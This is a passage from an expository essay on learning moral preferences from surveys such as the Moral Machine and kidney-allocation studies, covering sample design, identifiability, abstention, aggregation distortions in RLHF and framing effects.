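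The researchers needed a network trained on millions of decisions to find the refined model's features, so its success does not mean that an interpretable model could have reached 76.8% with little data. Now that the features are known, others can try them in small surveys. A follow-up experiment with 2,086 paid participants gives some reason to expect this to work. Among other things, it tested an exception for criminals that the researchers had noticed in the rule about people and animals. When the car was heading for a pedestrian who was crossing legally and a dog was on the other side, 65% of participants saved a criminal and 89% saved an ordinary man. The corresponding Moral Machine figures were 50% and 81%, so the exception appeared in both datasets, although the percentages differed.

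### A wrong answer from 649 people

The largest gap between the hybrid and the data was in the dilemma mentioned earlier, in which 99.4% of 649 respondents killed four people to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, each with equal numbers of people and animals, no crossing signal and at least fifty answers. In those, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people.

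Sampling error cannot explain the difference. If the true share were 25.5%, the standard error with 649 independent answers would be 1.7 percentage points, and the recorded share is more than forty standard errors away. Other dilemmas have the same problem. In one, the network predicted that 44% of respondents would choose to kill the group on the left, but none of the 1,124 respondents did.

Faulty records or a flood of automated answers seem more likely than a sudden change in moral judgment. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots before using the dataset. If many of the 649 answers came from one source, they give far less information than 649 separate opinions, and more answers from that source would only make the wrong result look more certain.

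A lookup table would reproduce the 99.4%. The network predicted 16.8%, because it had learned from similar dilemmas that people usually save the humans. Learning from similar dilemmas would also hide a real exception, if people had an unusual reason to treat one dilemma differently. Researchers would have to put that dilemma to a new group of people to tell a real exception from a fault.

### More people, more answers or more kinds of case

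Suppose a researcher can afford 12,000 answers and wants to estimate a single weight, which has a standard deviation of 1 across the population. In the best case, where every question is a close call between options that differ by one unit, one person's n answers determine that person's weight with a standard error of about 2/√n. The budget then buys roughly the following:

| Design | Standard error of the population average | Standard error of one person's weight |
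|---|---|---|
| 12,000 people, 1 answer each | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 people, 12 answers each | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 100 people, 120 answers each | 0.10 | 0.18 |

More people improve the estimate of the average, and more answers per person improve the estimates for individuals. A model with twenty weights instead of one would need many more answers from each person.

Moral Machine visitors gave few answers each. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* recommends "a few dozen" comparisons per person, but its own dataset averages 14 per person. Researchers who want individual profiles therefore discard most visitors. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* keeps 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas and did not return. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* keeps only people with 100 to 500 answers, who are unlikely to be typical visitors.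 For a different dataset, it describes preferences with 15 dimensions and keeps anyone with at least 20 answers.

Participants also drop out when a study asks for more answers. Of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check in the kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Older answers can also become less useful. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for stable participants.

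New kinds of dilemma can show whether features combine as a model assumes. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car is heading for a girl who is crossing illegally, and an old woman is crossing legally on the other side. About 66% of respondents saved the girl. When another dilemma added an adult woman to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. A weighted sum predicts no change, because the two added women cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law more readily when no adult is with them. A survey that showed only single pedestrians would not have revealed this difference, even with millions more answers.

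The evidence for this effect is less consistent than the evidence about criminals. Agrawal and colleagues report that their follow-up experiment mostly confirmed it, but the percentages in their supplement show the opposite, with 65% saving the girl when she was alone and 70% when she was with an adult. The column labels may be switched.

Researchers who study choices between gambles have also expanded the range of questions. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, an earlier dataset had 446 participants but only 150 different problems. With so few problems, a flexible network could memorize the answer to each one, and adding participants would do little to prevent that. A newer dataset, choices13k, has over 13,000 problems, and researchers have used it to fit a series of networks with progressively fewer constraints.

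### Choosing each question from earlier answers

In active learning, a computer chooses each question based on a person's earlier answers, so it needs fewer questions. Suppose someone is deciding which patient should get a kidney, and we want to know how many extra years on the waiting list would, for them, outweigh having a dependent child. If their figure is between 0 and 16, we ask about 8 years, then about 4 or 12 depending on the answer, and so on. Four consistent answers narrow the figure to a range of one year. Four randomly chosen questions would leave a range of more than five years on average.

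The weakness of this search is that each question relies on the earlier answers. If the person first says that 8 years are not enough but later settles on 3, the search will never return to the lower half of the range. Bayesian methods don't rule out any figure completely, so they can recover, but only by asking extra questions.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tested how much this matters, using simulated people who answered between 5 and 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features. One adaptive method asked about the pair closest to the boundary between its two predicted answers. The other was Bayesian and looked for the question with the most informative answer. The Bayesian method usually did better, and compared with random questions it performed as follows:

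| Simulated person | Result of Bayesian adaptive questions |
|---|---|
| Has stable weights but slips when options are close | More accurate, even with a lot of noise |
| Changes weights early, 5 features | More accurate again within about 10 to 20 questions |
| Changes weights after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Has weights that fluctuate from question to question | More accurate only if the fluctuations are small |
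| Uses if-then rules instead of a weighted sum | Slightly more accurate with many features and over 30 questions, otherwise equal or worse |
| Uses features missing from the model | Smaller advantage as more features are missing |

Random slips are therefore a fairly minor problem. Active learning does badly when the person's values change or when the model misrepresents how the person makes decisions, because the computer then chooses questions that resolve the wrong uncertainty.

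Real people seem to have several of these problems at once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models trained on different sessions with the same participant made significantly different predictions. In the kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, much like the simulated people who simplified their weights. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, participants described thresholds that resemble if-then rules. These findings don't show how often adaptive questions would fail with real respondents, because the comparison between adaptive and random questions used only simulated respondents.

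The simulation study suggests ignoring a person's first few answers or giving recent answers more weight. Both remedies require some idea of when people's answers become consistent. Both also reduce the usable data, which is a large loss in a short survey. Dropping five answers from a Moral Machine session, for example, would leave eight.

The number of questions required also depends on whether the researcher needs accurate weights or only good decisions, because an error in the weights changes a decision only when it reverses the order of the options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated adaptive questioning with five features and a learner that knew the correct choice rule. After 100 forced choices, the estimated weights, which sum to one, were still off by a total of 0.16. But decisions based on the weights estimated after only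 25 questions lost about 1% of the available utility on average.

Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of questions per person realistic and think hundreds would be a burden. When they let the simulated people answer "undecided" and used those answers as information, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. They warn that real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the gain may be smaller when the questions are not adaptive.

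## What more data of the same kind cannot reveal

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. We can prove that a quantity isn't identifiable by finding two different values that would produce exactly the same data. More data of that kind would then fit both values equally well. A more flexible model wouldn't help. A neural network trained on a billion forced choices could predict the next one very accurately, but those choices still wouldn't show which of the two values is correct.

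Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the kind of data. Ge and colleagues proved that the spread of people's weights is not identifiable from one comparison per person but can be from two.

### Strong values and careful answers

To separate how much a person cares from how consistently they choose, we can add a consistency parameter, β, to the logistic choice rule:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

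With a β of zero, the person flips a coin. With a very large β, they almost always choose the option with the higher utility. Because utility is a sum of weighted features, multiplying the utility difference by β has the same effect as multiplying every weight by β. The choices therefore depend only on the product of the two. Here are two invented people who must decide whether to spare one additional child:

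| Person | Weight on a child | β | Product | Chance of sparing the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot, answers carelessly | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Cares a little, answers carefully | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

If their other weights differ by the same factor of four, these two people will have the same choice probabilities in every dilemma, and we could not tell them apart even with a million answers from each.

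Researchers usually deal with this by convention, either setting β to 1 or fixing the total size of the weights, as Flanigan and Si did. For a single person, this is harmless because the predicted probabilities stay the same and the ratios between the weights are still identifiable. The model can therefore still learn how many adults this person would trade for a child.

The convention matters once a researcher combines several people's weights. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about whether youth should count in favour of a kidney patient. Ann gives youth a weight of +1 and has a β of 3, while Ben gives it a weight of −2 and has a β of 1. Their average weight is −0.5, so on average they are against favouring the young. A model that sets β to 1 for both will estimate weights of +3 and −2, with an average of +0.5. Ann's opinion has counted three times as much as it should because she answers more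 consistently. The group norm in the model of Kim and colleagues is an average of products like these, so it has the same problem if some respondents are more consistent than others.

### Values and decision process

The logistic rule also assumes that β is positive, meaning that people choose what they value more often than not. If we reverse the sign of β and of every weight, their product stays the same, so the model predicts the same choices. Someone who spares the child 73% of the time might value children, or might want them dead and usually choose against that preference. The choices are consistent with both explanations, although the second is absurd.

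In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so more data could add nothing. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The reward function corresponds to the values in a learned moral decision model, and the planner to its decision process.

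Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. Without some assumption about the planner, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not narrow down their values.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three silly explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

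- The person wants nothing and follows fixed rules, which happen to match their behaviour.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image, which reverses both the reward function and the planner and needs a program of nearly the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which the few operations involved are short to write.

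Their further claim, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, is only a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to specify which human tendencies are biases and how strong each one is, that people and cultures disagree about what is rational, and that a very long search for a simple account has failed. But a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, for instance if the brain contains something like values and a procedure for acting on them. The argument also seems to apply equally to physics, where we could "explain" everything with a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if simplicity ruled out all three silly explanations, we could not use it to distinguish a person's values from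 their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and describes an attempt to infer values with only a weak assumption. The method learns a person's biases and rewards together but pulls the estimated planner toward optimal behaviour, which excludes the mirror image.

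A positive β is a normative assumption of the same sort, and nobody is likely to object to it. Other cases are harder. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared whether a kidney patient had any dependents but not how many. This could be a considered view that what matters is whether anyone relies on the patient, or a shortcut they would disown if someone pointed it out. Both would produce the same choices, so a model can predict those choices without distinguishing between the two. But a hospital that wants to follow people's values without copying their shortcuts needs to know which it is, because the answer determines whether a patient with four dependents should come before a patient with one. Asking people for their reasons, as the interviewers did, provides a different kind of data that can help, although people may misdescribe why they chose something.

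The reluctance to swerve raises the same issue. Agrawal and colleagues count it among a person's values, but someone else could treat it as inertia and remove it before using the model to make decisions. The two models would fit the Moral Machine data equally well but steer the car differently.

### What a 50–50 split can mean

Suppose half the respondents in a survey would save A and half would save B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that this result fits three very different populations if each answer comes from an anonymous person who had to choose one side:

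| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right response differs for each of these populations. If everyone wavers, a designer might average out the noise. If there are two settled camps, the designer would have reason to personalize the system or negotiate between the camps. If people have no preferences, the designer would have reason to ask a better question or leave the decision open. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two populations produce the same anonymous forced choices, any test based on those choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

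They describe each question with three numbers. Code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and let m be a person's average response if we could ask them the same question many times. Then:

- μ is the average of m across people, or the direction in which the population leans.
- τ is the variance of m across people, which measures settled disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that express no preference.

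They assume that a person with no preference who has to choose flips a fair coin. The share of forced choices for A is then (1 + μ)/2, so the survey identifies μ. For the other two numbers, it gives only limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|  and  τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

| Recorded split | Possible share with no preference | Possible settled disagreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0% to 100% | 0 to 1 |
| 70–30 | 0% to 60% | 0 to 0.84 |
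| 90–10 | 0% to 20% | 0 to 0.36 |

A lopsided result allows a narrower range of interpretations, but even a 90–10 split could mean that a fifth of the responses expressed no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible and that the limits do not depend on the logistic rule or any other choice rule.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Repeating a question reveals settled disagreement because settled people give the same answer again, while waverers often don't. To see the exact relationship, multiply two answers together. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so its average equals 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. For two different people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is the average of m². Subtracting one from the other gives:

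disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = (average of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2

The difference between the two rates is therefore half the settled variance. Suppose 60% of a population is settled, with equal numbers on each side, and the other 40% answers at random. Two different people disagree 50% of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time, because only the random 40% change their answers, and they do so half the time. The difference is 0.3, so τ is 0.6.

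Asking the same question again cannot show why the other 40% answer at random. They might be wavering or have no preference, and in both cases their second answer would be a new coin flip. An option to abstain separates these two groups, because α is then the share of people who use it. Abstention alone would not separate the waverers from the 60%, so a researcher who wants all three numbers needs both methods.

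Keswani and colleagues repeated questions in this way in their kidney survey. If everyone departed from their usual answer 10% of the time, a rate within the range they found, two answers from the same person would disagree 18% of the time. On a comparison that split the group evenly, τ would then be 0.64 out of a maximum of 1, so most of the disagreement would be settled.

This calculation and the identity both assume that a person's two answers are independent once we know their leaning. Memory would break that assumption. If everyone flipped a coin the first time, and half of them repeated their answer from memory while the rest flipped again, disagreement within a person would fall to 25%, and the formula would give a τ of 0.5 for a population with no settled views. Waiting a few weeks before repeating the question weakens the memory but gives people time to change their minds, and those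 changes would be measured as wavering.

Assuming a fair coin is also optimistic. If people with no preference tend to let the car stay on course, the survey will record a majority preference for staying on course that doesn't exist, and even μ will be wrong. The three numbers also don't show what people disagree about. A high τ could come from people reading the question differently, and α combines ties, refusals and options that people find impossible to compare.

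Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from the model used in their proofs. They created questions for which the right response was to average out noise, to personalize or to ask again, and gave all three types the same forced-choice results. A rule that used only forced choices did little better than guessing. Adding repeated pairs of answers helped it identify the questions that called for personalization, and adding answers with an option to abstain helped it identify those that called for asking again. It reliably identified all three types only when it had both. For each question, the rule had 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to abstain.

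Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data. For 95% certainty on a single question whose τ and α both lie 0.1 from the cut-offs between responses, it calls for about 960 answers with an option to abstain, 15,300 repeated pairs and 61,300 ordinary answers. These numbers are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. Still, measuring abstention seems to take less data than measuring settled disagreement, which makes sense because abstentions are directly visible.

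Real people differ by degree in how settled their moral judgments are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each annotator's judgments varied within a theme with how much they would have varied if that annotator had answered at random. In the PluriHarms dataset, most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their inconsistency varied gradually, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. A researcher therefore can't just remove a few careless annotators and assume that all remaining disagreement is between people with settled views.

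The Moral Machine is slightly better than an anonymous survey with one answer per person, because each session links several answers from the same visitor. A model that assumes how different dilemmas are related, such as Kim and colleagues' model, can use those links to estimate settled disagreement. But visitors could not abstain, so no analysis of their clicks can distinguish those who were torn from those who had no preference.

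### When the majority and the average disagree

Even if researchers knew that all disagreement was settled, they might not know which option is better on average. Suppose everyone chooses by the logistic rule with a β of 5, and the population looks like this:

| Group | Share of population | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for A | 70% | +0.2 | 73% |
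| Strong preference for B | 30% | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.16 on average | 51% |

A wins about 51% of the comparisons, yet B has the higher average utility. The minority's preference is five times as strong, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from an even split (49 percentage points instead of 23), because the logistic curve levels off as the probability nears 100%.

A survey with one answer per person reveals only A's 51% share. The results would look identical if everybody preferred A by 0.011. A single logistic model fitted to unlimited answers from the divided population would converge to +0.011, although the true average is −0.16.

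*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave an earlier and more general account of this problem. It uses "hidden context" to mean any information that affects people's answers but isn't given to the model, such as who is answering or which instructions they followed. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the money. These customers aren't representative of all students, but a representative sample could produce the same result if most students had no use for the grant.

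Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, a logistic model that ignores hidden context ranks options by how often they beat the other options in the comparisons. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking can therefore depend on which options the researcher compared.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined how often that happens, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the utility of each answer option for different groups of respondents, then calculated which option would win under different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could change the ranking in 306 of the questions and the winner in 136. The survey answers are real, but the utilities come from an assumed choice rule and the comparisons are hypothetical. The figures therefore show that the problem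 can arise with realistic opinions, but not how often it has affected a deployed model.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the worst possible loss. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any option could achieve, divided by the average utility of what the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that the method gives people half of what they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone follows the logistic rule with the same β, and the number of people is unlimited. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

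(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. Consistent people are harder to learn from in this respect, because someone who always picks their preferred option shows which option they prefer but not how strongly. Someone who chooses with some randomness picks their preferred option more often when they care more.

The proof uses a population much like the one in the table. A small minority gives one special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The majority gives the special option 0 and every other option a tiny positive utility. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits evenly. The special option has a much higher average utility than the others, but the data don't show which option it is, so any method has to guess.

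Asking each person more questions doesn't help if the method still follows majorities. Gölz and colleagues adjust the group sizes slightly so that the special option loses narrowly to every other option. A method that avoids such options, as most respectable voting rules do, will then almost never choose this one, however many answers people give. In their analysis, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning chatbots on human comparisons, can do worse than this minimum. When the tuned chatbot also has to stay close to the original, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

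These results are all worst-case theorems, so they do not establish how much average utility a typical survey loses. The loss would be little or nothing in populations where most people feel about equally strongly.

Ge and colleagues found that one comparison per person can reveal the average weights, which seems to conflict with the result from Gölz and colleagues. But Gölz and colleagues compare fixed options, whereas Ge and colleagues allow any comparison and assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. If the difference between A and B could be shrunk to a tenth of its size, the majority would prefer A by 0.02 and the minority would prefer B by 0.1. A would then win only 48% of comparisons, so most choices would favor B, the option with the higher average utility. This happens because the logistic curve is almost straight for small differences, which makes the share of choices nearly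 proportional to average utility. A researcher can shrink a difference in years on a waiting list this way, but not a difference in the number of children in front of a car. The method also works only if the same weights apply to large and small differences.

### How many repeats are enough

Another way to recover the average is to ask each person the same question several times. If someone chooses A 73% of the time, we can use the logistic curve to infer a preference of 0.2, then average these preferences across people. Shirali and colleagues show that even two answers per person help, because we can use them to estimate how much preferences vary and correct the fitted model. Their correction is an approximation suited to mild disagreement. Given the true average preference and variance in the 70–30 example, the corrected model would predict that A wins 62% of comparisons, compared with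 31% without the correction and an actual rate of 51%.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) derive how many repeated comparisons a researcher needs from each context to rank options correctly by average utility. A context is one person with one task, so the same person can prefer different language models for different tasks. They assume that everyone follows the logistic rule with the same known β and that repeated answers are independent. The number of repeats needed per context grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. When the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the number needed roughly triples. They prove that this many repeats are enough and that no method can succeed with a slower rate of growth.

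The proof that fewer answers per person are not enough extends the comparison between the divided population and the one where everybody prefers A by 0.011. Let p be a person's probability of choosing A. With one answer per person, a researcher can learn the average of p. With two, the researcher can also learn the average of p², and with d, the averages of all powers up to p to the power d. A person's utility difference is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which no finite combination of those powers equals exactly. So for any d, there are two populations that match on every average the researcher can measure but rank the options in opposite orders. The gap in average utility that can go undetected in this way shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats only has to grow with the logarithm.

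The number of repeats needed also depends on the method of analysis. An obvious approach is to estimate each person's utility difference, limit it to the possible range of −1 to 1, and take the average. For someone whose true difference is 1, the limit lowers every overestimate to 1 but leaves underestimates unchanged, so the average is too low. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats this approach needs grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², which means 10,000 times as many when the gap Δ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001.

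One of their better methods counts how often a person chose A (W times out of d) and estimates the utility difference as:

(1/β) × (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

Applied to the 70–30 example with a very large number of people, it gives:

| Times each person answers the question | Estimated average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.005 |
| 2 | +0.008 |
| 4 | +0.001 |
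| 5 | −0.005 |
| 10 | −0.033 |
| 100 | −0.14 |
| True value | −0.16 |

The method needs at least five repeats to favour the right option. With five, the estimate is so close to zero that a researcher would need about 20,000 people to be confident of its sign, so repeats do not replace a large sample.

Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that stops after a random number of repeats in each context and gives later ones more weight to compensate. The average number of repeats then stays constant no matter how small the gap is, although some contexts still need many. In their simulations, the average was between 1 and 2.24.

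They tested the methods on simulated populations and on a semi-synthetic one. To build the latter, they grouped real prompts from the chatbot comparison site Arena into 30 clusters and fitted utilities to the votes in each. In both tests, the obvious approach needed many more repeats in difficult cases, while the other methods were stable. The simulated users were built to follow the logistic rule and could not remember their earlier answers. Nobody in these experiments judged a moral dilemma, and a person who has just decided whom a car should kill will probably not decide afresh if asked four more times. Even Arena, where voting is easy, averaged fewer than three votes per user by January 2024, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

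### Care and strength again

If people differ in consistency, even unlimited repeats would not determine the average utility. Suppose the 30% who favour B prefer it by only 0.2 but have a β of 25, because they think hard about every answer. The product is still 5, so they choose B just as reliably as before, however often they are asked. But the average utility of A minus B is now 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.08, which makes A the better option. Gölz and colleagues, like Aiyer and Shao, avoid this ambiguity by assuming that everyone has the same β. Without that assumption, the researcher cannot tell whether the minority answer so consistently because they care more, and so deserve extra weight, or because they are more careful.

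Response times might help. In a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The drift v is the speed at which evidence builds up and reflects the strength of the preference. The distance a to the boundary reflects caution. With the amount of noise as the unit of measurement, the model gives:

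P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))  and  average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Choices again depend only on a product, here the drift times the distance to the boundary, but the average time depends on the ratio of the distance to the drift. Someone with a fifth of the drift and five times the distance would make the same choices and take 25 times as long on average. Kim and colleagues found that people answered more slowly in close dilemmas, which fits this account because a weaker preference means a slower drift.

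*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of a varied population, even from anonymous people, when choices alone cannot. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning the amount of evidence a person needs before answering, so it solves the problem of the mild majority and the strong minority but not the version in which the minority is simply more cautious. To separate caution from strength, a researcher would need several timed answers from each person and would have to assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. In a survey, the response times would also include reading time.

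## How the form of the question changes the answer

Every moral dataset records answers to particular questions. If researchers add an option, reword one or ask again a week later, the same people may answer differently, and a model fitted to the new answers will have different moral weights. Psychologists call a change in answers caused by presentation alone a framing effect.

Random changes in answers largely average out in a big sample, but systematic changes push most answers the same way, so asking more people doesn't remove them, just as it doesn't remove the bias from an unrepresentative sample.

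### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some participants that option. They recruited about 3,000 people from the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed the attention checks. The survey asked how to program self-driving cars, with one question for each of eight features. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a version with two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

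When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was added as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer. The two-option answers closely matched the pattern in the Moral Machine, so the difference probably comes from the extra option rather than from the sample or the simpler questions.

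People who want equal treatment evidently don't pick at random when forced to choose. If they did, the 97.9% who chose equal treatment would have split evenly without that option, and at most about 51% of the two-option group would have saved women. The limits that Saravanan and colleagues derived for forced choices assume that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either option. Applied here, those limits would imply that at most 25% of people had no preference between saving men and saving women, yet almost everyone who could choose equal treatment did so.

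Many respondents may use gender only as a tie-breaker. In the Moral Machine, where the groups could also differ in other ways, such as whether they were crossing legally, the preference for saving women was weak. When a question varies only gender, respondents have no other reason to choose, so even a slight preference can decide almost every answer. A model fitted to these answers would give gender a large weight, even though the respondents wanted the car to ignore it.

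In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that a car that treats everyone equally could just as accurately be said to "indiscriminately kill", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this intermediate wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions.

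The wording may not account for the whole drop, because the second study used a convenience sample from a different website. But 92.6% still chose to ignore gender, 88.8% chose to ignore fitness and 84.7% chose to ignore social status. Lawfulness was the main exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also report previously unpublished answers from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The data cover the final positions for 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the midpoint. For species, number of lives, age and crossing legally, the most common position was not the midpoint, and the answers clearly leaned the same way as in the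 main survey. Only social status showed a clear mismatch, because visitors' choices had favoured people of high status but on the slider they asked for equal treatment.

The sliders avoid the word "kill", but they also suggest an answer, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's 13 choices. Anyone who left a slider alone counted as agreeing with the forced-choice result, and only 190,862 people moved the least-used slider. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among only the people who had moved the slider in question, so the starting position is unlikely to explain everything. But these volunteers had just chosen between victims 13 times and may have wanted to be consistent.

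"Equally" is also vague, because it doesn't specify whom a car that ignores gender should hit. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the word with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and social status. Each dilemma appeared three times, once with each rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate.

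Putting the studies together shows how much the result can depend on the wording:

| Impartial option | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow one of the three specific rules | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The first two rows come from Bigman and Gray and the third from Paulo and colleagues, whose sample was much smaller. Most people refuse to use gender under every wording. For age, the majority view reverses depending on the wording, and the slider data also suggest that many people do want to favour the young. Because these effects are systematic, collecting more answers to one version would not show how people would answer the others.

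Awad and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret such conflicts. People may have one stable set of preferences that each method measures imperfectly, or they may have inconsistent preferences that have not yet settled, with each method drawing out a different part. Better questions should get closer to people's preferences if those are stable, but if they are unsettled, a researcher who chooses a format is partly choosing what the model will learn.

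The result for social status fits the second interpretation better, since people can lean toward a doctor in particular dilemmas and still reject a rule that favours doctors. Bigman and Gray make a similar argument about race. If a survey forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars. In their third study, 993 Americans compared a car that considered only things like the number of lives and whether it had to swerve with a car that also considered age, gender and status, and 89.9% preferred the first. This suggests that the German commission's ban on using personal features would be popular, although the Moral Machine data suggest the opposite.

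### Declining to choose

People also hesitate when choosing between patients. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes hesitation as pervasive in research on kidney allocation, even in controlled experiments. To measure the effect of forcing a choice, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups of about 60 Americans the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, based on the patients' age, drinking and number of child dependents. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also flip a coin and did so for 30% of its answers.

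A researcher could leave the coin flips out or count each as half a vote for either patient. Neither method reproduces the answers of the group that had to choose:

| | Share for the more popular patient, all 15 questions | Share on question 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had to choose | 83% | 90% |
| Coin flips left out | 89% | 81% |
| Coin flips counted as half votes | 77% | 64% |

On question 10, 35 of 62 people chose to flip a coin. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 97% of the people who would have flipped a coin on that question must have chosen the more popular patient when that option was unavailable. Across all 15 questions, the figure is about 71%. The differences in the overall shares are statistically significant, although the study's test pools the votes without accounting for each person having cast 15.

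The same patient won each question in both groups, so forcing a choice changed only the size of the majorities. That could still matter to a hospital. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A system trained on the forced choices would almost always reject the heavier drinker, even though most respondents would have given both patients an even chance.

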